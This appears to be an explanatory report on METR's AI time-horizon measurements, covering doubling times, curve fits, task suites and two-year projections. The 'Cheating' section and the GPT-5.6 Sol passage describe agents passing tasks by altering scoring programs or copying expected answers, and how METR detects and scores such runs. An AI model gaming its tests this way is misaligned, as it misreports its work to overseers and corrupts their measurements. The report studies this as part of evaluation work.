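Some projects outside the suite suggested that models could already do much longer work. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR staff member, describes agents that wrote a web browser and a compiler (a program that turns source code into instructions for a computer) and moved a very large game to another platform. Each project would have taken a person working alone weeks or months. The results had flaws, and the specifications were unusually exact, so these projects don't show that a model would succeed half the time on typical tasks of that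 length. But they convinced the staff member that by the end of 2026 agents would fail fewer than half of all 24-hour tasks, and that METR might struggle to build tasks long enough to find the agents' limit.

### Cheating

An agent can get a passing score without doing the work, for example by altering the scoring program or finding the expected answer and copying it. Researchers call this reward hacking. It affects time horizon estimates because, unless it is detected, METR's scoring program records the run as a success.

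METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for signs of cheating in the run records. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. They also check whether the model ran out of its token budget, since that would count against it even though it might have finished the task with more tokens.

Every way of scoring a cheated run can bias the estimate of a model's time horizon. If reviewers count the run as a failure, they assume that the model couldn't have done the task honestly. If they leave it out, they assume that the remaining runs are typical, which overstates the horizon of a model that cheats mainly on tasks it can't do. If they count it as a success, the horizon partly measures the model's skill at fooling the scoring program.

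Near the ceiling, the choice of how to count runs with cheating can change the measured horizon severalfold. Suppose reviewers find that the model that passed 70% of its runs at 16-hour tasks cheated in 20 of every 100 runs, all of which had passed. With the same slope in each case, counting those runs as successes keeps the horizon at 52 hours. Counting them as failures gives a success rate of 50% and a horizon of 16 hours. Excluding them leaves 50 passes in 80 runs, which gives a success rate of 62.5% and a horizon of about 32 hours.

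A single published horizon therefore depends on a judgment about how to count cheating, and the interval doesn't cover that judgment. This makes no difference for a model that hardly ever cheats, but if a model cheats often on long tasks, a forecaster needs the estimates under each rule. Other exclusions raise the same problem, since METR also has to restart some runs after technical failures. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* has to assume that reruns and the removal of crashed runs are unrelated to how the runs would otherwise have ended.

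### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next major update on 20 November 2026. They wrote in its title that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". The new suite, TH2, adds more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The update covers public models, so it provides no direct evidence about the three Claude models that Anthropic had finished but not released by early November.

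With the longer tasks, METR could again give estimates for the strongest public models. The work-week horizon for models such as GPT-6 Astra goes well beyond the 24-hour tasks in the METR staff member's prediction. Faisal relays The Information's account that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between two doubling times METR had calculated from TH1.1, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A new set of tasks could easily have produced a break in the trend, so the agreement is evidence that the fast growth wasn't peculiar to the tasks in TH1.1. The evidence isn't independent, because METR built both suites and applied the same basic idea to them.

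Measuring human times is an even bigger difficulty for such long tasks. If four people each spent a 40-hour week on one task, METR would have to pay for 160 hours of skilled work to time it. Thirty such tasks would take 4,800 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person, and some attempts would fail and add nothing to the average. METR already relied on estimates for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1. Someone who guesses that a task takes a week could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and if the estimates for most of the long tasks were wrong in the same direction, the horizons of all the strongest models would shift together.

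METR also included tasks that need judgment and that matter for automating AI research. Models did badly on two of these, grading philosophical arguments and designing AI tests, and Newsroom America quotes no horizon for either. It's hard to see how METR could calculate one for the design task, because its staff found none of the designs useful. If a model fails every time, there is no task length in the data at which it succeeds half the time, and any horizon shorter than the shortest task fits equally well.

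So a work-week horizon applies to work with a checkable result and doesn't mean that models can do a week of every kind of research, even within AI development. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist long sceptical of AI benchmarks' relevance to real work, welcomed METR's move toward more creative tests. He wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and said that a fuller understanding would need much more work. Two kinds of task are too few to show how fast judgment is improving, but they give METR a baseline for measuring later models.

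### The uneven link between time and difficulty

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces. It could be steep in one range and nearly flat in another, so long as longer tasks never became easier on average. With it, they found the nearly flat stretch between about 2 and 30 minutes.

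Where difficulty barely rises with task length, a small improvement in a model can greatly lengthen its horizon. In the extreme case, all tasks between 2 and 30 minutes would be equally hard. A model slightly too weak for them would have a horizon of 2 minutes, and a slight improvement would raise it to 30 minutes, or almost four doublings on METR's chart.

To check that the spline wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted the results in the fifth, then repeated this for each group. Two versions of the flexible method beat the straight-line assumption on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves were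 nearly the same.

The finding weakens the case for the overall trend less than it might seem. METR doesn't use release dates when it estimates horizons, so the method doesn't build in exponential growth, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth. They also calculated a general ability score for each AI system without converting it into human time. After they stretched and shifted these scores to fit METR's scale, the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). METR's chart therefore seems to track steady gains in ability on its tasks quite well. The conversion of those gains into minutes is less certain, especially for the models of 2023 and 2024.

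The labels matter for forecasting when models will do month-long tasks. TH1.1 stops at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising evenly beyond that. If week-long tasks are only a little harder for AI than day-long ones, horizons could jump from a day to a week with a modest gain in ability. If they are much harder, horizons could stall even while models kept improving at the usual rate. Either is plausible, because a long project may consist mostly of ordinary steps that a competent agent can repeat, but it also gives early mistakes more time to spread.

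### Unrealistic tasks and unrepresentative testers

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR Graph*, from January 2026, criticizes the data rather than the curve. He objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that the people timed doing them are a small and biased sample.

METR largely concedes the first point. In its own studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR's *Notes* describe a related test on SWE-bench Verified, in which the software projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' fixes that had passed the automatic tests.

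If half of an agent's passing work were unusable at every task length, even a 100% pass rate would yield only 50% usable work, and the agent would have no 50% horizon for tasks it sometimes failed. METR adds that human feedback, or more effort to get good work out of the agents, could improve the result. The maintainers' 50% rejection rate therefore applies to agents working alone under particular conditions and is not a fixed limit.

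METR counters that unrealistic tasks affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons were very different. This supports using the chart to estimate the pace of progress, but only where the time a task takes humans predicts whether a model will succeed. METR found only a weak link between human time and model success on tasks that involve understanding video. In a 2026 study cited by Nguyen and Fithian, Matthias Mertens and colleagues found that human time was a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A horizon for such work would be hard to interpret, whatever its trend.

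The problems critics raise about human testers bias the estimates in different directions. METR's testers are new to each project, which makes horizons look longer. But METR averages only successful attempts, and people who fail would often have needed more time than those who pass, so hard tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

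The testers' motivation could matter more. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, compares Claude's success at each task length with that of METR's testers and finds that Claude had roughly caught up with them. But the post also says METR has acknowledged that its testers didn't have especially strong incentives. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 would match them only on tasks up to about 36 minutes. Yet the estimated date at which Claude reaches human level would move only from early to late 2026. Both results are rough because they depend on extending the human and AI curves to where they cross, but they show how an error that greatly changes the task length at which Claude matches people can have a modest effect on the estimated date.

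ErnestScribbler found the same for METR's own horizons. If METR's testers were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of four months, that would make a forecast about five months too early or too late. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

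The doubling time would change more if the bias varied with task length. The 91-fold growth from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 means a doubling about every 4.9 months. If METR's human times were right for the short tasks but twice too long for the five-hour ones, the true growth would be about 46-fold and the doubling time 5.8 months. If METR instead gave the harder tasks to its stronger testers, its times for the long tasks would be too short, and real growth would be faster than the chart shows. The published data don't show who timed which task, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the records that would settle it.

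## Fitting a trend to the measurements

A forecaster fits a line to a set of time horizons, and the slope of that line gives the doubling time. METR has published doubling times from 89 to 196 days for overlapping sets of models, because the slope depends on where the line starts and on the tasks used to measure the horizons. Forecasters also disagree about whether the line should be straight.

### Calculating a doubling time

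Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, describe METR's method as a linear regression on the logarithm of the horizon. If *h* is a model's horizon and *t* is its release date in days, the equation is

log₂ *h* = *a* + *b* × *t*

The left side rises by 1 each time the horizon doubles, so *b* is the number of doublings per day and 1/*b* is the doubling time in days.

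Two models are enough for a rough estimate of the doubling time. OpenAI released the first GPT-4, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, on 14 March 2023. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 320 minutes, on 24 November 2025. The later horizon is about 91 times the earlier one, which is 6.51 doublings. Dividing the 986 days between the releases by 6.51 gives 151 days per doubling.

METR's doubling time for models released since 2023 is 131 days. It is lower than the two-model estimate because METR's regression also uses the models in between. The regression's *a* and *b* minimize the sum of the squared gaps, counted in doublings, between the line and the measurements. The table compares the two lines for seven models from METR's TH1.1 tests, with all horizons in minutes.

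| Model | Days after first GPT-4 | Measured horizon | Line through first and last model | Regression line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4, later version | 237 | 3.6 | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 426 | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 713 | 60 | 92 | 67 |
| o3 | 764 | 121 | 116 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 877 | 214 | 194 | 159 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 986 | 320 | 320 | 284 |

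Horizons hardly grew in the first 14 months, so the line through the first and last models passes far above GPT-4o. The regression line passes closer to GPT-4o because it starts lower, at 1.5 minutes, and climbs more steeply. It doubles about 7.5 times in the 986 days, or once every 131 days. METR's own regression includes other models, so its exact match with this one is partly luck.

METR's confidence interval for this figure is 107 to 161 days, which includes the two-point answer. The regression treats each estimated horizon as the true one.

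 The very uncertain value for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore counts as much as the firmer ones for older models.

### Choosing the data

| Models released | Task suite | Doubling time (days) | Confidence interval (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | TH1 | 196 | 162–223 |
| 2019 to 2025 | TH1 before 2023, TH1.1 after | 196 | – |
| Since 2023 | TH1 | 165 | 129–211 |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 | 107–161 |
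| Since 2024 | TH1 | 109 | – |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 | – |

A trend fitted to the full series uses the most data. Horizons grew so much between 2019 and 2025 that a twofold error in any one of them barely changes the slope. The fit also averages over several ways of improving models, which is an advantage if future progress is as uneven as past progress.

METR didn't run any model from before 2023 on TH1.1. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a heavily altered scaffold, so METR reused their old values. Growth also sped up within the series. If GPT-2 could do two-second tasks in February 2019, time horizons doubled about every 222 days from then until the first GPT-4, compared with every 151 days afterwards. Projecting from the end of 2025 at 196 days per doubling therefore assumes that growth will be slower than its average over the previous three years.

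A window that starts in 2024 gives more weight to reasoning models and agents, the systems most like those a forecaster wants to predict. However, it begins just before horizons crossed the range of 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. The horizon rose from 5 minutes with GPT-4o to 60 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling every 80 days, and then doubled every 113 days up to Claude Opus 4.5. The 89-day doubling time is therefore short in large part because the window includes a range that models cross easily.

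Short windows also magnify measurement error. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Across that range, the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet could be anywhere from 76 to 182 days, even if Sonnet's horizon is exactly right. The same calculation over the longer period since the first GPT-4 gives 128 to 176 days.

For a projection from the end of 2025, a doubling time of 131 days is the best single choice. It comes from one task suite and includes both the flat months after GPT-4 and the jump that followed. The 89-day and 196-day figures are reasonable for a faster and a slower case. The difference matters within a year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR staff member, calculates that the long-run rate implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, a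 doubling time of 131 days gives 45 hours by then, and 89 days gives 122 hours.

A forecaster also has to decide which models to include. METR fits its trend to frontier models, which suits forecasts of what the best system will be able to do. If it included every model, the slope would partly reflect how many small, cheap models developers released each year. Selecting frontier models also introduces a bias, because a model whose horizon METR overestimates is more likely to count as frontier. The newest horizons have the largest errors, so this bias probably makes growth look slightly too fast. Including models just below the frontier makes little difference. Adding Claude Opus 4, which scored below the earlier o3, to the seven models above leaves the doubling time at 131 days.

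The choice of task suite affects the estimated doubling time almost as much as the start date does. Moving from TH1 to TH1.1 shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, both for models since 2023 and for those since 2024. METR considers TH1.1 the better suite. Combining the first GPT-4's horizon on TH1 with Claude Opus 4.5's on TH1.1 would lengthen the two-point estimate from 151 days to 167.

METR's reported November 2026 figure was about 3.6 months, or 110 days. A forecaster who chose 131 days at the end of 2025 was therefore somewhat too cautious, and one who chose 196 days was much too cautious.

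### Constant doubling

The main argument for a constant doubling time is that it fits the measurements well with only two parameters. According to Ge and colleagues, METR's original trend line accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of frontier models' time horizons.

METR also tried a linear curve, which adds the same number of minutes each year, and a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted much better than either for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. That comparison ended before most of the growth in 2025, and the full series became slightly less straight on a log scale once METR added its TH1.1 estimates. The comparison is good evidence that growth was roughly exponential over those six years, but weaker evidence that the doubling time will stay the same for the next two years.

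### A shrinking doubling time

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has used superexponential curves, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. One argument for them is that an engineer who can plan a one-month project, notice mistakes and recover from them can usually manage a two-month project without learning much more. If the same is true of AI, each further doubling should require a smaller improvement in the model.

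Another argument is that a system able to match people on projects of any length would have an infinite horizon, which a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches. AI that speeds up its own development could also shorten the doubling time, even if each doubling were as difficult as the last.

Small changes in the doubling time add up quickly. Suppose the next doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The total time for an unlimited number of doublings is then

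131 + 131 × 0.9 + 131 × 0.9² + … = 131 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,310 days

If the projection starts in late November 2025, the horizon would become infinite in mid-2029. Human task time would stop being a useful unit long before then, but the calculation shows why a superexponential forecast depends heavily on how fast the doubling time shrinks.

In August 2025, a commenter on tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, read the AI 2027 version's superexponential line as reaching four hours at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, and the commenter didn't expect any model that year to do eight times better. The frontier missed the date by only a few months, as Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, puts the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026. That rules out the exact line the commenter read, but is consistent with a slightly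 later curve of the same shape.

The speed-up on Anthropic's internal index is some evidence of a shorter doubling time, though Infobae reports that METR's overall estimate of the company's speed-up has a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up on the index from about 1.7 times to 1.9. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

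Even a real speed-up wouldn't prove that growth is superexponential, because the doubling time could have dropped once and then stayed constant. To tell the difference, a forecaster would need to see whether it keeps falling over several more doublings.

### A logistic curve

A logistic curve, also called a sigmoid, starts out almost exponential and later levels off at a ceiling. It grows fastest in absolute terms at its inflection point, which is at half the ceiling. Ge and colleagues fitted one to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They presented a plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and said the data couldn't rule out either.

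The logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to the measured horizons had a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes, against 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But they fitted their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors in doublings. Putting the first GPT-4 at 10.8 minutes instead of 5.4 is an error of only 5.4 minutes, but it is a full doubling, the same as putting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 346 minutes instead of 173. The logistic curve also has an extra adjustable parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons aren't fair.

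They had a reason to expect a plateau beyond the fit itself. In their second model, overall capability is the product of two parts:

*h* = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

Base capability is what a model can do without reasoning, and reasoning capability is the gain from training it to work through intermediate steps. Each follows its own logistic curve over time, and the reasoning part is zero for models without that training. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, the total looked exponential because reasoning capability grew as growth in base capability slowed. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough.

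Ge and colleagues also prove a simplified version of this result for a product of *k* logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, the product grows like e^(*kx*), where *x* is time. Each time a curve passes its inflection point, the growth rate falls by roughly one unit, and after the last one growth nearly stops. With two curves, the product grows at first like about e^(2*x*), then like e^*x*, and then levels off.

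This simplified version predicts that doubling times will lengthen as parts mature, but METR's doubling times became shorter. The fitted model avoids this conflict by adding reasoning suddenly, with o1-preview in September 2024. It can therefore describe the past, but it cannot predict when another such addition will arrive.

Later measurements contradict both fitted curves. On TH1, o3 scored 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 109 in July. A logistic curve that passes near those values and reaches its inflection point in June must level off at around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added to its chart in December but wasn't among the 15 models, scored 289 on the same suite, though its interval was too wide to rule out a 200-minute ceiling. The work-week horizons measured in autumn 2026 are about 12 times that ceiling, far too large a gap for a change of suite to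 explain.

The two-part model does little better. If horizons had grown from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes at the long-run rate of 196 days per doubling, they would have reached about 15 hours when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. The two-part curve should have been below the exponential by then, but METR's estimate for models such as Astra is well above it, at about 40 hours.

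### How far the curves part

A logistic curve with a higher ceiling remains possible. METR objects that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. For example, if the underlying doubling time is 131 days and the horizon is 320 minutes, the current doubling time would be about 138 days with a ceiling of 100 hours and about 132 days with a ceiling of 1,000 hours. Both are well within METR's interval of 107 to 161 days.

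The next table compares three curves that pass through Claude Opus 4.5's horizon. All values are in hours.

| Date | Logistic, 100-hour ceiling | Constant doubling every 131 days | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 24 November 2025 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 31 December 2026 | 32 | 45 | 59 |
| 31 December 2027 | 77 | 309 | 1,750 |

In February 2025 all three trends fall within METR's interval of 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a forecaster can't choose between them by examining the 2025 data more closely. By the end of 2027, the lowest gives a time horizon of about two weeks of full-time work and the highest gives most of a working year.

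The 2026 data don't settle the question either. When OpenAI released Astra in early September, the curves gave horizons of 20, 24 and 26 hours. METR's estimate of about 40 hours suggests faster growth than any of them, but a twofold error in a single horizon estimate would account for the whole difference. Refitting each curve with a shorter doubling time would also bring it closer to the new value.

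The same problem arose with Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Its 12-hour horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact, and quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The 2026 results are strong evidence against an early plateau and against the old seven-month doubling time, but they don't show whether growth has settled at a faster constant rate, is still accelerating, or will slow at a horizon of weeks or months.

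### Checks from other tests

Results from other tests can show whether METR's doubling time depends on its particular tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning problems. Its author couldn't afford to time people, so four language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach each of five scores on each problem. The resulting horizons rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. They doubled every 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months.

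That doubling time is about 146 days, close to METR's 131. The total growth, 94-fold in 32 months, is also close to METR's figure of 91-fold growth between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Like Epoch's analysis of the same benchmark, this fit shows no clear change of pace in 2024, but there are few early data points.

The human times are the least certain part of this analysis. The four language models' estimates of them sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The author made his own estimates for three problems before seeing the models' estimates, and his were about a third as long for the lowest score and an eighth as long for the highest. Adjusting all the times to match his lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months, because an error that grows with task length changes the slope of the trend as well as its level. WeirdML supports a doubling time of roughly five or six months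 on problems that METR didn't write, but provides little support for one of three months.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. It first estimated that this length doubles every eight months and later revised the figure to 4.7 months, which raises the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. METR's estimate fell similarly, from about seven months to about four, and this agreement makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks created the faster trend. But METR's suite also includes cybersecurity tasks, and success on them is easy to check automatically, so the agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

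ECI, a broader measure, gives a similar doubling time. Epoch finds that it has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024. Naam cites five points per doubling of the 80% horizon, so at that rate of growth the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days. This is comparable with METR's doubling time of 131 days, because METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%.

The close match between 130 and 131 days is to be expected, because the five-point rule came from horizons METR had already measured. If horizons double every 131 days while ECI rises 14 points a year, ECI will rise about five points per doubling even if the two are otherwise unrelated. Using that ratio to convert ECI growth back into a doubling time only recovers the original 131 days. The conversion adds information when it predicts the horizon of a model METR hasn't yet tested, since METR's later measurement can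 then test the prediction.

Predictions for individual models have been rough. Aigazine's *Epoch data shows Gemini 3 Pro leads* reports that Epoch used ECI to predict horizons of 4.9 hours for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. If METR's horizons varied as widely as the seven in the regression example, typical errors would be a factor of 1.7, although Aigazine calls the method very accurate because it explained 92% of the variation in METR's results (an R² of 0.92). METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours, twice the prediction. The predicted ranking was also wrong, since Lee reports that GPT-5.2 held the record until Claude Opus 4.6 came out. ECI can extend the overall trend while METR lacks long enough tasks, but a forecast that starts from a single model's ECI-based horizon could easily be four months too early or too late.

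## Projecting the trend two years ahead

A projection needs only a starting horizon, a doubling time and a target date. If *h*₀ is the starting horizon, *D* the doubling time and *T* the time ahead, the projected horizon is

*h*(*T*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*T*/*D*)

*T* and *D* have to be in the same unit, such as days, and *T*/*D* is then the number of doublings. The same formula, rearranged, gives the time until the horizon reaches some length *H*:

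*T* = *D* × log₂(*H*/*h*₀)

The arithmetic is easy. Most of the work lies in deciding how far to trust the result.

### The projection from January 2026

At the end of January 2026, a forecaster could have started from the time horizon of 320 minutes (5.33 hours) that METR had just published for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. METR's doubling times give a slow case of 196 days (models since 2019), a middle case of 131 days (since 2023) and a fast case of 89 days (since 2024). In the middle case, the time horizon would double 5.57 times in two years (730 days), which is 48-fold growth.

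| Doubling time (days) | Doublings by November 2027 | Growth | Projected horizon (hours) | Working months of 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 | 3.7 | 13-fold | 70 | 0.4 |
| 131 | 5.6 | 48-fold | 250 | 1.5 |
| 89 | 8.2 | 294-fold | 1,570 | 9 |

Seventy hours is a little under two weeks of full-time work. In that time, a good programmer new to a project might learn its code and add one substantial feature. In 250 hours the same person might write a small compiler, and in 1,570 hours they might build and debug a fairly large product alone. These examples give only a rough sense of scale, and the work has to be the kind METR tests, with a clear specification and a result that a program can check.

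The model would fail half of such tasks. For an employer who needs four successes in five, the 80% horizon is more relevant. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that draws on METR's data file, puts it at roughly a tenth to a quarter of the 50% horizon for recent models. If that ratio holds, the middle case for November 2027 is 25 to 63 hours at 80% reliability, or about three days to a week and a half of work.

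### Testing it on early 2026

Anthropic released two stronger models within five months of the starting date, providing an early test of the projection. All horizons in the table are in hours.

| Model | Released | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days | METR's estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 5.3–60.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | early April 2026 | 9 | 11 | 15 | at least 16 | 8.5–55.1 |

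Both models did better than even the fast case. People who forecast by judgment also underestimated progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a METR researcher wrote that the software engineering predictions they had made on 14 January, a month earlier, already felt "much too conservative".

The intervals are too wide to conclude that the doubling time had fallen below 89 days. All three projections for February lie inside the interval for Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, the slow case of 8.6 hours is just above the interval's lower end of 8.5 hours.

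METR's March 2026 correction makes even this close call uncertain. METR had made a mistake in regularization, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. According to Metavert, the correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12.0, and the one for Opus 4.5 from 5.33 hours to about 4.9. The table therefore compares an uncorrected starting value with corrected results. With a starting value of 4.9 hours, the slow case for early April is 7.9 hours, which is below the interval for Mythos Preview. So whether that model rules out a 196-day doubling time depends on the correction. Even with the corrected starting value, it does so only if that value is exact, and the value's corrected interval runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

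How accurate the projections look also depends on the success rate used. Metavert lists an 80% horizon of 49 minutes for Opus 4.5. The middle case, with a doubling every 131 days, projects 72 minutes by 5 February, almost exactly METR's figure of 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. The middle case was too low again in April, when its projection was 100 minutes and the figure for Mythos Preview was 3.1 hours. The fast case, at 139 minutes, was also too low.

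Time horizons grew much less at other companies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, has a 50% horizon of 6.4 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, has one of 5.7 hours, slightly below the 5.9 hours of GPT-5.2, released in December. The case for a faster trend in early 2026 therefore rests on two models from one developer. METR's estimate of the doubling time for the whole period since 2023 hardly changed, going from 131 days to 129, with an interval of 104 to 158. The back-test is evidence against the slow case but doesn't show which of the other two is more likely.

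### Error in the starting value

METR changed its estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon twice in about three months. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a forum post from December 2025, quotes the original figure of 289 minutes. METR raised it to 320 minutes in January and lowered it to about 294 in March. Changes of that size matter little, because at 131 days per doubling, the step from 289 to 320 brings every projected date forward by 19 days.

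The statistical error is more serious. METR's January interval for the model runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so the true value could be about half or twice the estimate. If it is half the estimate, the horizon reaches every later length, whether 10 hours or 1,000, one doubling time (131 days in the middle case) later than projected.

The fitted curve can also hide odd results. A commenter on the post noted that Opus 4.5 succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks that take people 2 to 4 hours but on about half of those that take 4 to 16 hours. METR's curve has to fall as tasks get longer, so it can't show that rise. The point where it crosses 50% is a compromise between the two groups.

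For some models, cheating leaves no usable starting value. According to Metavert, METR calculated three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026: about 11.3 hours counting cheated runs as failures, about 71 hours excluding them, and more than 270 hours counting them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, so two forecasters starting from this model with the same 131-day doubling time could still disagree by 20 months about when AI will reach any given longer horizon.

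### Error in the doubling time

An error in the doubling time has a larger effect the further ahead the projection goes, because it compounds with every doubling. METR's interval for the 131-day estimate runs from 107 to 161 days. Starting from 5.33 hours, those two doubling times give 57 and 26 hours after one year, a ratio of 2.2. After two years they give about 600 and 124 hours, a ratio of 4.9, and after three years the ratio is nearly 11. The uncertainty in the starting value matters more than the uncertainty in the rate during the first year, and the two are about equal at 22 months.

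METR's interval measures the uncertainty in the average rate since 2023, but the rate over the next two years may differ from that average. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025 up to August, every 185 days in 2024, and every 210 days over the longer record. If the pace up to August had continued, a projection for the end of 2025 based on the 2024 rate would have been about 40% too low. Greenblatt had also thought much faster growth was possible, with a horizon of perhaps eight hours by August 2025, but that didn't happen.

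A related projection went wrong faster, because of one unusually strong model. It concerned how long a task a model can do without first writing out any reasoning, which is much shorter than METR's horizons. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* revisits this projection, which the same evaluators had based on data from 2019 to April 2026. Their median prediction was that the horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. When they tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, they put its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Astra had nearly saturated their tasks, so they allowed a range of 8 minutes to an hour, but even 8 minutes is above the level predicted for 2028.

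### Error in the shape of the curve

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, which gives a horizon of 37 hours after one year and 250 hours after two. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as on the accelerating curve from the previous section, the horizon is 46 hours after one year and about 1,130 hours after two. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the horizon is 32 hours after one year and 134 hours after two. The shape of the curve therefore makes little difference to a one-year forecast, but over two years it can matter as much as the rate of growth.

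Growth could also drop to a slower constant rate. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post on METR's January figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending on compute. Two more years of tenfold growth would take Opus 4.5's 5.33-hour time horizon to about 530 hours. One year of tenfold growth and one of threefold would take it to about 160. The forecast could easily be right that growth will slow but wrong about when, and a one-year delay would more than triple the 2027 result.

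### A change of tasks

A projection in METR's hours refers to a particular set of tasks, and METR may be using a different set by the target date. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, the estimates for the seven models listed in its comparison typically changed by 0.6 doublings (the root mean square), or a factor of about 1.5. Some of that was ordinary measurement noise.

Using tasks from another source can shift the measured horizon further. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours on METR's tasks and 37.7 hours on WeirdML's. The difference is 1.7 doublings, or about seven months of progress at the middle rate.

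METR had already called TH1.1 nearly saturated in its February 2026 progress report, so anyone projecting to 2027 could have known that METR would replace it. A forecaster can't predict how difficult the new tasks will be, but can widen the range to allow for that uncertainty.

### Combining the errors by simulation

Adding up the worst cases would give a range that is much too wide, since the errors will rarely all point the same way. A simulation instead draws each error at random, computes the result, and repeats this thousands of times.

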